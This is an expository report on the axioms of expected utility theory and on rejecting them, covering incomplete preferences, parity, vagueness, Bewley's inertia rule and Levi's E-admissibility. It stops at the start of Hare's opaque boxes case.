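# Giving up the axioms of decision theory: incomplete rankings, violations of independence and non-transitive preferences

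## Expected utility theory and its four axioms

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. On this account, a rational agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theory in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem behind it in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to cases where the probabilities are not given.

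The theorems derive the formula from a few axioms, which are conditions on preferences alone. So anyone who thinks the formula is wrong as a standard of rationality has to reject at least one axiom. Some philosophers and economists hold that a rational agent may leave some options unranked. Others hold that risk, ambiguity or fairness can rationally affect preferences in ways the independence axiom forbids. A smaller group defends preferences that run in a circle.

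### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1.

If someone would be more upset to win nothing after turning down a sure prize than to win nothing in an ordinary raffle, the theory treats these as two different outcomes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that if a theorist may always split outcomes more finely, any pattern of choice can be made consistent with the axioms, so the theory rules nothing out. Defenders of the theory therefore need to limit which differences a rational agent may care about.

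The basic relation is "at least as preferred as", written ≽. Two others follow from it:

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Y (X ∼ Y) when both hold.

These definitions allow for a preferential gap, in which neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds. A preferential gap is different from indifference.

The notation pX + (1 − p)Z stands for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, where X and Z may themselves be lotteries.

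### The axioms one by one

Completeness is the axiom that for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A person violates it if, given an apple and an orange, they prefer neither but don't consider them equally good. The example comes from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of all four axioms.

Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. Her preferences violate transitivity because she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three.

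Independence is the requirement that, for any X, Y and Z, and any probability p above 0 and below 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and juice to a coin flip between coffee and juice, because the chance of juice is the same either way. Violations are easy to find. Gustafsson describes a person who prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each, so independence requires the same preference in both. The choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953 are the famous case of this kind. The axiom can be stated in several strengths, and this version is a strong one. The standard derivation requires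 only that a strict preference between two options is preserved when both are mixed with a third in this way.

Continuity requires that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then there is some probability p for which pX + (1 − p)Z ∼ Y. Someone violates it if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however tiny, for the second bar. Many people think they have preferences like this, yet they accept a small risk of death when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

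Continuity also has critics, notably people who think that some catastrophes are not worth risking for ordinary gains at any odds. That dispute is separate from those over completeness, independence and transitivity, and this report does not discuss it further.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries X and Y

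X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU(X), the expected utility of X, is the sum of u(outcome) × probability over the outcomes of X. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit: if u works, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and nothing else does. The mathematics is not in dispute. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, even carried out the proofs of existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, software that checks each step of a proof mechanically. People argue about the axioms.

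An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the theorem works. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking alone does not determine how close Bangkok is to Cardiff in the traveller's preferences. To measure that, we can offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

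Now compare two new lotteries:

- M gives Bangkok with probability 1/2, Cardiff with 1/4 and Amsterdam with 1/4. Its expected utility is 0.375 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.625.
- N gives Cardiff with probability 0.6 and Amsterdam with 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.6.

So the traveller prefers M, narrowly.

The axioms imply the same result without any utilities. Continuity guarantees that an indifference point such as 3/4 exists. Independence permits replacing the Bangkok prize in M with the lottery that the traveller finds exactly as good, which turns M into a 5/8 chance of Cardiff and a 3/8 chance of Amsterdam. This step also assumes that the traveller treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same final odds. Independence also implies that the traveller prefers a larger chance of Cardiff to a smaller one, and 5/8 is more than 0.6. Transitivity links these comparisons, and completeness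 ensures that in each one the traveller either prefers one option or is indifferent.

Rescaling the utilities does not change the ranking of M and N. With utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for the three cities, M scores 3.5 and N scores 3.4. But preserving the order of the cities is not enough to preserve this ranking. If Bangkok had a utility of 0.5 on the original scale from 0 to 1, the cities would keep their order, but M would score 0.5, below N. Bangkok's utility must therefore match the indifference point, which cannot be worked out from the order alone.

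The utilities come from the traveller's preferences, so explaining those preferences by the utilities would be circular. The utilities also don't measure pleasure or allow a comparison between two people. Two travellers can both have exactly the preferences above even if Cardiff is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other. The theorem also allows caution about money. If u($0) = 0, preferring $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million only means that u($1 million) is more than half of u($3 million). No utilities fit both preferences of the person in Gustafsson's example, because the other preference requires u($1 million) to be less than half of u($3 million).

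The axioms also imply nothing about how anyone arrives at a choice. An encyclopedia article also titled *Decision Theory* stresses that rational agents only act as if they maximised expected utility, and that the formula is a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, not a procedure itself. Gustafsson treats completeness similarly. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

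### What remains when one axiom goes

Each axiom does a different job, so dropping each one leaves a different kind of theory.

Without completeness, a set of utility functions can represent the traveller's preferences in place of a single function. Suppose the traveller cannot settle how good Bangkok is, and every value from 0.6 to 0.8 seems defensible. The expected utility of M then ranges from 0.55 to 0.65. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5, which is lower than M's on every function in the set, so the traveller prefers M. N has an expected utility of 0.6, which is lower than M's on some functions and higher on others, so the traveller neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

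If we drop independence but keep the other axioms, we still get a single ranking of all lotteries, but it is no longer linear in the probabilities. Under expected utility theory, raising the chance of Cardiff from 50 to 51 per cent at Amsterdam's expense adds 0.01 to expected utility, and so does raising it from 99 to 100 per cent. An agent not bound by independence may care much more about the second increase, because it removes the risk.

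We lose more by dropping transitivity. If the traveller preferred Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, a utility function would have to give Cardiff a higher number than Bangkok, Bangkok a higher number than Amsterdam, and Amsterdam a higher number than Cardiff, which is impossible. A theory can still compare options in pairs, and give each pair a number for how strongly the agent favours one option over the other, but it cannot place every option on a single scale.

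### Norm, description or convenience

Whether an example counts against an axiom depends on how the axiom is used. It can be a norm, a condition that a rational agent's preferences should meet. It can also be a description of how people behave, which experiments can test directly. If most people violate independence, the description is false, though the norm could still be correct. Or the axiom may only be a modelling convenience, needed to prove a theorem. Richard Jeffrey, who built a rival to Savage's theory, admitted this of one of his own conditions: "The axiom is there because we need it".

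How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. Many economists have identified preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On that view, people satisfy completeness almost automatically, since a person faced with an apple and an orange will end up doing something. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think of preferences as judgments that explain choices. Completeness is then a substantive demand, because someone can pick the apple without having judged it better than the orange or exactly as good.

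The theorem does not by itself show that anyone should maximise expected utility. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, calls such results "interpretative rather than prescriptive" because they start from an agent who already has a complete ranking and so already knows what to choose. They can guide only someone who finds the axioms compelling, and no theorem shows that anyone should. Manski's example is a farmer who wants to maximise profit and has to decide what to plant without knowing future prices or yields. Such a farmer has no obvious reason to care whether this choice is consistent with choices from menus they will never face. Manski concludes that a rational choice need only avoid dominated options, roughly those that another available option matches or beats however things turn out or, where probabilities are known, in the chance of reaching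 each level of welfare.

Savage took the opposite view. In the passages that Manski quotes, he wanted the axioms in order "to police my own decisions for consistency", and he reported that whenever he noticed that his preferences formed a cycle, he felt uncomfortable and found that at least one of them was no longer really a preference. This is decent evidence about Savage, but it has less force against people who examine a cycle carefully and still endorse every step, as defenders of non-transitive preferences claim to do.

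### When nobody supplies the probabilities

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probability of each outcome is given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* contrasts their interpretation of probabilities as objective chances with Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey's interpretation of them as an individual's degrees of belief. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has only degrees of belief to go on.

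In Savage's theory, the options are acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. A state is a way things might be that the agent does not control. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: when comparing two acts, the agent should ignore any states in which both give the same outcome. Four vouchers illustrate this principle.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
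|---|---|---|
| f | cinema ticket | boat trip |
| g | concert ticket | boat trip |
| f′ | cinema ticket | ice cream |
| g′ | concert ticket | ice cream |

Someone who prefers g to f must also prefer g′ to f′. The dry column is identical within each pair, so only the difference between the cinema and the concert can matter. The shared column plays the role of the shared lottery Z in the independence axiom, but this requirement is stated without using the probability of rain.

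Savage derived both a utility function and a unique probability for every event from this principle and his other axioms. An agent's beliefs, as well as its desires, can therefore be derived from its preferences. The principle assumes that choosing an act does not change how likely the states are. If taking voucher g made dry weather more likely, a person might choose it for the sake of the boat trip, and the comparison with f′ and g′ would no longer hold. In real decisions, the choice often does affect these likelihoods. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking, for example, cannot use "how long I live" as the state, because smoking affects it. Savage's theory requires a state that smoking does not affect, such as how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco.

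### Choosing over time

So far we have considered only single choices. The most discussed arguments for the axioms involve a series of choices, and we need some more terms to describe them.

A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening example, a new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers a better-paid assistant post (C) to A, an associate post (B) to C, and A to B. A dean offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, charging $20 for each swap. The professor accepts each offer and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The example bears on rationality only if the professor knows in advance which offers are coming, because losing money to someone who knows more doesn't show that one's preferences are defective.

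What the agent gives up in a money pump need not be money. A souring of an option A, usually written A⁻, is a version of A that is slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening, usually written A⁺, is slightly better in one such respect and otherwise the same. Money-pump arguments generally assume that an agent who strictly prefers C to A does so by a large enough margin to also prefer some slightly soured version of C to A.

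Whether the dean gets the $60 depends on how the professor approaches the series.

Under myopic choice, the professor treats each offer as if it were the only one, accepts all three and loses the money. Naive choice is similar. A naive agent picks the plan with the best result and starts it without asking whether they will stick to it. Ulysses would have chosen naively if he had planned to hear the sirens and sail on but left himself untied.

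An agent with foresight uses backward induction, predicting its later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones. At the last offer, the professor would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean ending up with A and being $60 poorer, which is worse than stopping at C, so the professor would refuse it. That makes the first offer a trade of A for C at $20. The professor considers contract C worth that price, so the professor accepts the trade and stops there. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats this pump, but he constructs others that it does not defeat.

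The remaining approach is resolute choice, in which the agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if they would prefer to depart from it when considering a later choice alone. A resolute professor decides at the outset to keep A and turns the dean down every time. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina defended similar approaches for agents who violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences to honour an old plan "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". It adds that if the professor does care about keeping to plans, that concern should already be part of the outcomes.

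## What it is for a ranking to be incomplete

A preferential gap looks like indifference from the outside. In both cases the agent has no preference between A and B and just picks one if forced to choose. The usual way to tell them apart is to sweeten one of the options, for example by adding a bonus to A to get A⁺. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, any bonus makes it prefer A⁺ to B. If there is a gap, the agent can prefer A⁺ to A and still have no preference between A⁺ and B.

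In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone who has time to save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both. The person loves both parents and has no preference about which of them lives. The government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims, so saving the father comes with a small bonus. The person would rather have the counselling than not, but still has no preference about whom to save. Trivial choices can work the same way. Someone torn between bowling and a picnic can remain torn after hearing that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents.

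The bonus has to be small, because most people would stop hesitating if the picnic came with a free car. An agent can therefore leave two options unranked and still have clear preferences between each of them and many other options.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa used cases like these against the completeness axiom in 1974, and Joseph Raz later adapted the argument from preference to value. In the standard example, A is a career as a clarinettist, B is a career as a lawyer, and A⁺ is the same clarinet career with ten dollars more in salary. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, set the argument out like this:

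1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A⁺ is better than A.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.

Conclusion: neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, so they are not equally good either.

To see why the conclusion follows, suppose that one of the two careers is at least as good as the other. Since neither is better (premise 1), each must be at least as good as the other. A⁺ is better than A, so by transitivity A⁺ is at least as good as B. But A⁺ is not better than B (premise 3), so B must also be at least as good as A⁺. Since A is at least as good as B, transitivity implies that A is at least as good as A⁺, which contradicts premise 2.

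This proof uses transitivity, so someone who rejects transitivity can accept all three premises and deny the conclusion. If A⁺ is three lumps of sugar, A is one and B is two, the coffee drinker of the previous section passes the test for a gap even though their ranking has none, because their indifference isn't transitive. The careers example is harder to explain this way, because anyone can see a difference of ten dollars between two contracts.

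### Gaps in preference and gaps in value

If we replace "better" with "preferred", the premises describe a person's attitudes, and the conclusion is that this person's preferences are incomplete. This is an objection to completeness as a norm only if we add that the person is not irrational. In the version about value, the conclusion is that the careers themselves have no complete ranking.

Neither conclusion implies the other. A patient who has never compared two treatments may have no preference between them even though one is better in every way. Someone who loves music may firmly prefer the clarinet career even if neither career is better. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) point out in *Consequences of comparability* that it is sensible to say "I prefer vanilla to chocolate although I'm not sure it's better".

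Bales and colleagues argue that it can be rational to regard two goods as incommensurable in value, and that anyone who does so will have incomplete preferences. The second claim holds if a preference is a judgment about which option is better, but not if people may also prefer things as a matter of taste.

Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes a different link, on which X is better than Y if and only if everyone is required to prefer X to Y. Two careers can then lack a ranking because reason permits several attitudes to them, even if each individual has a complete ranking. Dorr and colleagues object that this analysis gives strange results. Suppose reason requires everyone either to prefer X to Y or to be indifferent, but permits either attitude. On Rabinowicz's analysis, X is then at least as good as Y, and Y is not at least as good as X, but X is not better than Y.

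### Incomparability and parity

Philosophers have explained the hard cases in four main ways.

Raz accepts all three premises and concludes that the careers are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incomparable when no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. It reserves "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale, though Raz uses the two words interchangeably.

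The best reason to believe in incomparability is that the careers differ in several ways and nothing seems to determine how much each difference matters. Ranking them would require a rate for trading artistic satisfaction against security, and any exact rate looks arbitrary. Derek Parfit made the same point about two pains, one longer and the other more intense, and John Maynard Keynes made it about probability in 1921. Keynes thought that rain is sometimes neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely as not.

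Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, also accepts the premises, but denies that the options are incomparable. She thinks options can also be "on a par", a fourth positive relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her main argument against incomparability is the chaining argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the better creative artist, and making one of them slightly better wouldn't change this. But Mozart is clearly better than some hopeless sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors from the hopeless one up to Michelangelo, each slightly more talented than the one before. Chang holds that such a small difference in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

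This looks a lot like the paradox of the heap, or sorites, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that if "comparable with" is vague, the chaining argument is most plausibly just another sorites. If it is precise, comparability may stop at a particular sculptor, and someone who believes in incomparability has no reason to grant Chang's assumption that a small step never turns comparability into incomparability. Her conclusion seems to need that assumption.

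The difference between incomparability and parity matters in practice to Chang, because she thinks that nobody can justify a choice between incomparable options. It matters much less to the structure of a ranking, since in both cases neither option is at least as good as the other. Bales and colleagues treat the two cases alike.

### Vagueness

John Broome argued in 1997 that the hard cases are vague. On his view, it is neither true nor false that the clarinet career is better, much as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. So premises 1 and 3 are not true, because they deny something that is indeterminate.

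Broome's argument rests on his collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. His idea is that X then has an advantage over Y, and any advantage is enough to make X better.

The argument compares a fixed law career with a clarinet career whose salary rises from almost nothing to a fortune. At the lowest salaries the law career is better, at the highest the clarinet career is better, and in between there is a zone of hard cases. Suppose that throughout this zone it is false that either career is better. The zone presumably has no sharp edge, so near its upper end there are salaries at which it is still false that the law career is better, but neither true nor false that the clarinet career is. By the collapsing principle, the clarinet career is then better at those salaries, which contradicts the assumption that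 this is indeterminate. So a zone of incomparability would need sharp edges. Broome finds it more plausible that the whole zone is vague.

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, considers the collapsing principle dubious, and Dorr and colleagues give what looks like a counterexample. Sculptors are enlarging a bronze statue by soldering on a crown, and halfway through the job it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than it. The principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. So the statue would have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd.

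Someone can give up the principle and still think that the hard cases are vague. Dorr and colleagues do. They compare "neither career is better, but they aren't equally good" with "he's not bald, but he's not not bald either", which people say when they mean that he is not *definitely* bald or *definitely* not bald. Writers who argue for incomparability also tend to hedge at the crucial point. Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about the two pains, and Keynes wrote that there is "no answer".

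Chang objects that vague cases leave nothing to argue about. Once we decide to count the man as bald, no question remains, but if we decided to count the law career as better, Chang thinks the substantive question of how the careers compare would remain open. Dorr and colleagues reply with a long series of careers that alternate between music and law and gradually improve. For each neighbouring pair, we are tempted to deny that one is a good career and the other isn't. If we deny this every time, we can't say that the last career is good and the first is not. "Good career" must therefore be vague, but deciding where good careers begin feels just as substantive as comparing music with law. This example seems to merit more weight than Chang's contrast with baldness, which is an unusually trivial example of vagueness.

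### Ignorance

The simplest explanation is that one career is better or they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Then premise 1 or premise 3 is false. People are often unsure about much easier questions of value, so it would be surprising if they could always tell which of two very different lives was better.

But ignorance about value doesn't explain why someone would lack a preference. A person who is unsure which career is better can still weigh how likely each is to be better, and by how much. If the two careers come out exactly equal, adding ten dollars to one should make the person prefer it. If they don't, the person already has a reason to prefer one. Dorr and colleagues describe a similar case in which someone thinks that X may well be much better than Y, and is sure that Y is at most slightly better than X. Such a person could easily prefer X without judging that it is better.

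Ignorance of one's own preferences is a more promising explanation. Dorr and colleagues suggest that people who seem to have gaps in their preferences do have a preference, or are indifferent, but can't tell which. They draw on Timothy Williamson's argument that we are not always in a position to know our own mental states. Most of us have wondered which of two restaurants we would rather go to, as though there were a fact to discover. But it is hard to say what the hidden preference consists in if it shows up neither in reflection nor in consistent choices.

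### Could everything be comparable?

Dorr and colleagues base their case against incomparability on how comparative words work, not on any view about careers. They defend Comparability, the principle that for any gradable word F, if x and y are each at least as F as itself, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The if-clause is meant to exclude questions such as whether the square root of two is taller than the Eiffel Tower.

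Some of their evidence comes from everyday inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. This would be a mistake if the papers could be incomparable. We don't make the parallel inference with relations that can fail to hold in either direction. If my carburettor isn't part of your computer, we don't conclude that your computer is part of my carburettor.

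A defender of gaps might answer that speakers assume the papers are comparable. But "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" still sounds fine when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, and no listener would complain that the speaker was assuming too much.

Their stronger argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara is healthier than Sam. Now suppose that A⁺ just counts as a good career and A just falls short. The law career B can't be incomparable with both, because if B is good, it is better than A, and if B is not good, A⁺ is better than B. So the kind of gap in the small-improvement argument can't occur across the line between good careers and the rest, or across any similar line, such as the one between very good careers and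 the rest. But the reason for believing in gaps was that nothing fixes the exchange rate between music and law, and this is equally true of careers near such a line. If we allow gaps there too, small steps connect all careers, and Strong Monotonicity then implies that either every career is good or none is.

Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to these arguments and defend the possibility of incomparable values. A defender of gaps could reply that Strong Monotonicity is reliable when two things are far apart and fails only near the line, where we are seldom sure enough of the premises to use it. Dorr and colleagues respond that this doesn't explain why the general claim, that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't, also sounds obvious. Giving up the principle is a drawback, but comparability has one too, since it implies that some exact salary, to the cent, is the last at which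 the clarinet career is not better than the law career. Dorr and colleagues accept this, and say it is no harder to believe than that one cent can separate a good career from one that isn't good.

Dorr and colleagues extend the argument to preference. They hold that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee, and "like more" is a comparative. They conclude that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences. As evidence, they note that "she likes the vanilla more, but she doesn't prefer it" sounds incoherent, and that the natural way to express a preference in Irish or Finnish is with a comparative.

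Comparatives are also transitive, so this argument implies that nobody, however confused, has ever preferred X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. Dorr and colleagues accept this as well. A defender of gaps can reply, without disputing the grammar, that decision theorists are talking about something else, such as judgments of what is better or dispositions to choose. Dorr and colleagues concede that someone can judge A⁺ better than A without judging either one better or worse than B, but they deny that such judgments are preferences. Even if they are right about the word "preference", a person who has thought hard about both careers and still can't rank them needs to know what it is rational to do.

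### Aumann's doubts about completeness

Economists doubted completeness before philosophers began to discuss examples involving clarinettists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealisation. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought that other axioms also misdescribe real people, but that completeness is hard to accept even as a norm.

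Aumann questioned the completeness axiom for reasons that have little to do with conflicts between values. The axiom covers every pair of lotteries, including highly hypothetical ones that the person will never face, and he doubted that rationality requires a definite preference about those. Other choices may be too complex for the person to have a clear view. Someone may also be willing to make only rough comparisons. For example, they might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery that is mostly coffee with some chance of tea, and prefer the lottery when it is mostly tea, but decline to name the exact odds at which they would switch.

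Bales and colleagues add that there are infinitely many possible outcomes, while a person can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime. If rationality can't require the impossible, it can't require a coherent preference about every pair of outcomes. This argument is weaker if preferences are only dispositions, as in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It also leaves open whether a gap in someone's preferences is a settled attitude or just unfinished deliberation. The cocoa drinker's gap is harder to explain as unfinished deliberation, because they have made the comparison and stopped at a range of odds. Aumann built a theory for such people that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but drops completeness. Later theorists have represented them with a set of utility functions, which can include one for each switching point in the range.

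## Choosing with an incomplete ranking

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004) that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences of anyone who violates completeness but keeps the other axioms.

More precisely, suppose a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and every lottery is at least as preferred as itself. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

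X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X, u) ≥ EU(Y, u) for every u in U,

where EU(X, u) is the expected utility of X calculated with the function u. The person strictly prefers X if, in addition, at least one function gives X a higher expected utility than Y. If some functions favour X and others favour Y, there is a preferential gap. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues covers any finite set of prizes and many infinite ones, such as all sums of money from $0 to $1 million.

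The geometry behind the result is fairly simple when there are finitely many prizes. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows this for a closely related theorem. Independence implies that a preference between two lotteries depends only on how their probabilities differ. If the traveller welcomes a shift of ten percentage points from Amsterdam to Bangkok, they welcome it whatever else the lottery contains. Scaling a welcome shift up or down, or adding two together, gives another welcome shift, so the welcome shifts form a convex cone in the space of all possible shifts. Any closed convex cone is the solution set of a system of linear inequalities, and each inequality corresponds to a utility function. If preferences are complete, then for every shift, the person welcomes either it or its reverse. The cone then fills half the space, so one inequality describes it and one utility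 function is enough.

Aumann showed in 1962 that someone with incomplete preferences still has at least one utility function that agrees with all the preferences they do have. But a single function ranks every pair of lotteries, so it can't show which pairs the person leaves unranked.

Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. If X does at least as well as Y on two functions, it also does at least as well on any weighted average of them, so adding that average to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents. Theorists therefore often work with a convex set, which contains every weighted average of its members.

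We can picture the utility functions as members of a committee that ranks one option above another only if no member objects. This is only a metaphor when the decision maker is a single person, but *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions economic examples in which the decision maker is really several agents, each with their own utility function.

### Unsettled beliefs and Bewley's inertia rule

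Gaps can also come from unsettled beliefs. In work he circulated in 1986 and published in 2002, the economist Truman Bewley kept a single utility function but used a set of probability distributions over the states of the world. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) states his condition: f ≽ g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set.

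Suppose someone thinks that the probability of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and values small sums of money in proportion to their size. A friend offers a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The expected gain is $2 if the probability is 0.6 and −$2 if it is 0.4, so the person doesn't rank either betting or not betting above the other, and doesn't rank them as equal. The same is true of the opposite bet.

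These preferences don't determine what the person will do, so Bewley added an inertia rule, under which the person keeps the status quo unless the change is better under every probability in the set. Someone who follows this rule turns down both bets. If the friend raises the prize for rain to $16, the bet is worth at least 40 cents under every probability in the range, so the person accepts it.

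The inertia rule makes choices depend on where a person starts. Someone who already holds the original $10 bet will keep it, because giving it up isn't better on every probability either. The rule doesn't follow from the representation and has to be assumed separately. Bewley thought that preferences explain only some of a person's choices, so someone who picks one unranked option over another isn't contradicting their preferences.

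Values and beliefs can be unsettled at the same time. Nau shows that if we drop completeness from the standard axioms for this setting, we can represent such preferences with a convex set of functions. At least one of these must be a pair consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function, as every member would be in the obvious representation. In the others, a prize's utility can depend on the state in which the person receives it.

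This can happen when we average the views of two advisers. One puts the probability of rain at 0.2 and the utility of a prize at 0.2, and the other puts both at 0.8. If we average their probabilities, and also average the prize's contribution to expected utility in each state (probability times utility), the chance of rain is 0.5, but the prize has a utility of 0.68 in rain and 0.32 in dry weather, even though neither adviser thinks the weather affects its value. To get a representation that uses only pairs, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that preferences between prizes don't depend on the state.

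Nakamura and Yanagita start from a rule opposite to Bewley's, on which f ≽ g if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under at least one distribution in the set. These preferences are complete but not transitive. In the rain example, the person would be indifferent between no bet and the $10 bet, and between no bet and a slightly better bet that wins $11 or loses $9, but would prefer the better bet to the original. Nakamura and Yanagita study a family of preferences that includes both this rule and Bewley's. They imagine a person with several selves, each with its own set of distributions. The person regards f as at least as good as g if, for at least one self, f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every distribution in that self's set. Such preferences can violate both completeness and transitivity, and Nakamura and Yanagita work out what is needed to restore completeness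 or a weak form of transitivity.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

When preferences are complete, we can tell people to choose an option that is at least as good as every alternative on the menu. When some options are unranked, there may be no such option. Bales and colleagues point to Amartya Sen's distinction between this rule, which he calls optimising, and maximising, which means choosing an option that is not worse than any alternative. Maximising is always possible on a finite menu, even with unranked options.

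The maximality rule permits a person to choose any option unless they prefer another available option to it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more demanding rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the convex set.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose someone choosing a home can't settle how to weigh space against location. One utility function puts most of the weight on space and the other on location.

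| | Mostly space | Mostly location |
|---|---|---|
| House in the country | 10 | 2 |
| Flat in the centre | 2 | 10 |
| House in the suburbs | 5 | 5 |

The suburban house is maximal. The country house scores lower on the location function, and the flat scores lower on the space function, so the person prefers neither to the suburban house.

But the suburban house is not E-admissible. If we give the space function a weight of w and the location function a weight of 1 − w, the country house scores 2 + 8w, the flat scores 10 − 8w and the suburban house scores 5. The first two scores always add up to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more, and the suburban house is never best.

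Levi's rule can still allow a compromise. If the suburban house scored 7 on both functions, it would be best for any w between 3/8 and 5/8, even though it is best on neither of the original functions. The rule would allow it because the set is convex and so includes the mixtures with those weights.

Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, objects that Levi's rule permits choosing the compromise, here the suburbs, when either the country or the centre is the only alternative, but forbids it when all three are for sale. A defender of Levi can answer that no single way of weighing space against location supports choosing the suburbs from all three, because the suburbs beat the country only if w is below 3/8 and beat the centre only if w is above 5/8. I don't think this fully removes the oddity, because a person with a real gap in their ranking hasn't settled on any single weighting and may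 see no need to.

The person might also be able to toss a coin to decide between the country and the centre. The toss has an expected utility of 6 on both functions, so on the multi-utility theory the person prefers it to the suburbs. When the toss is available, the suburbs are no longer even maximal.

### Hare's opaque boxes

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare published a case that poses a problem for almost any theory of how to choose when your ranking has gaps. You have no preference between prizes A and B, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change this. Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which goes in the right, and you don't see the result. Then they add a dollar to the right box in front of you. You may take one box.

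| | A is on the left | B is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B⁺ | A⁺ |

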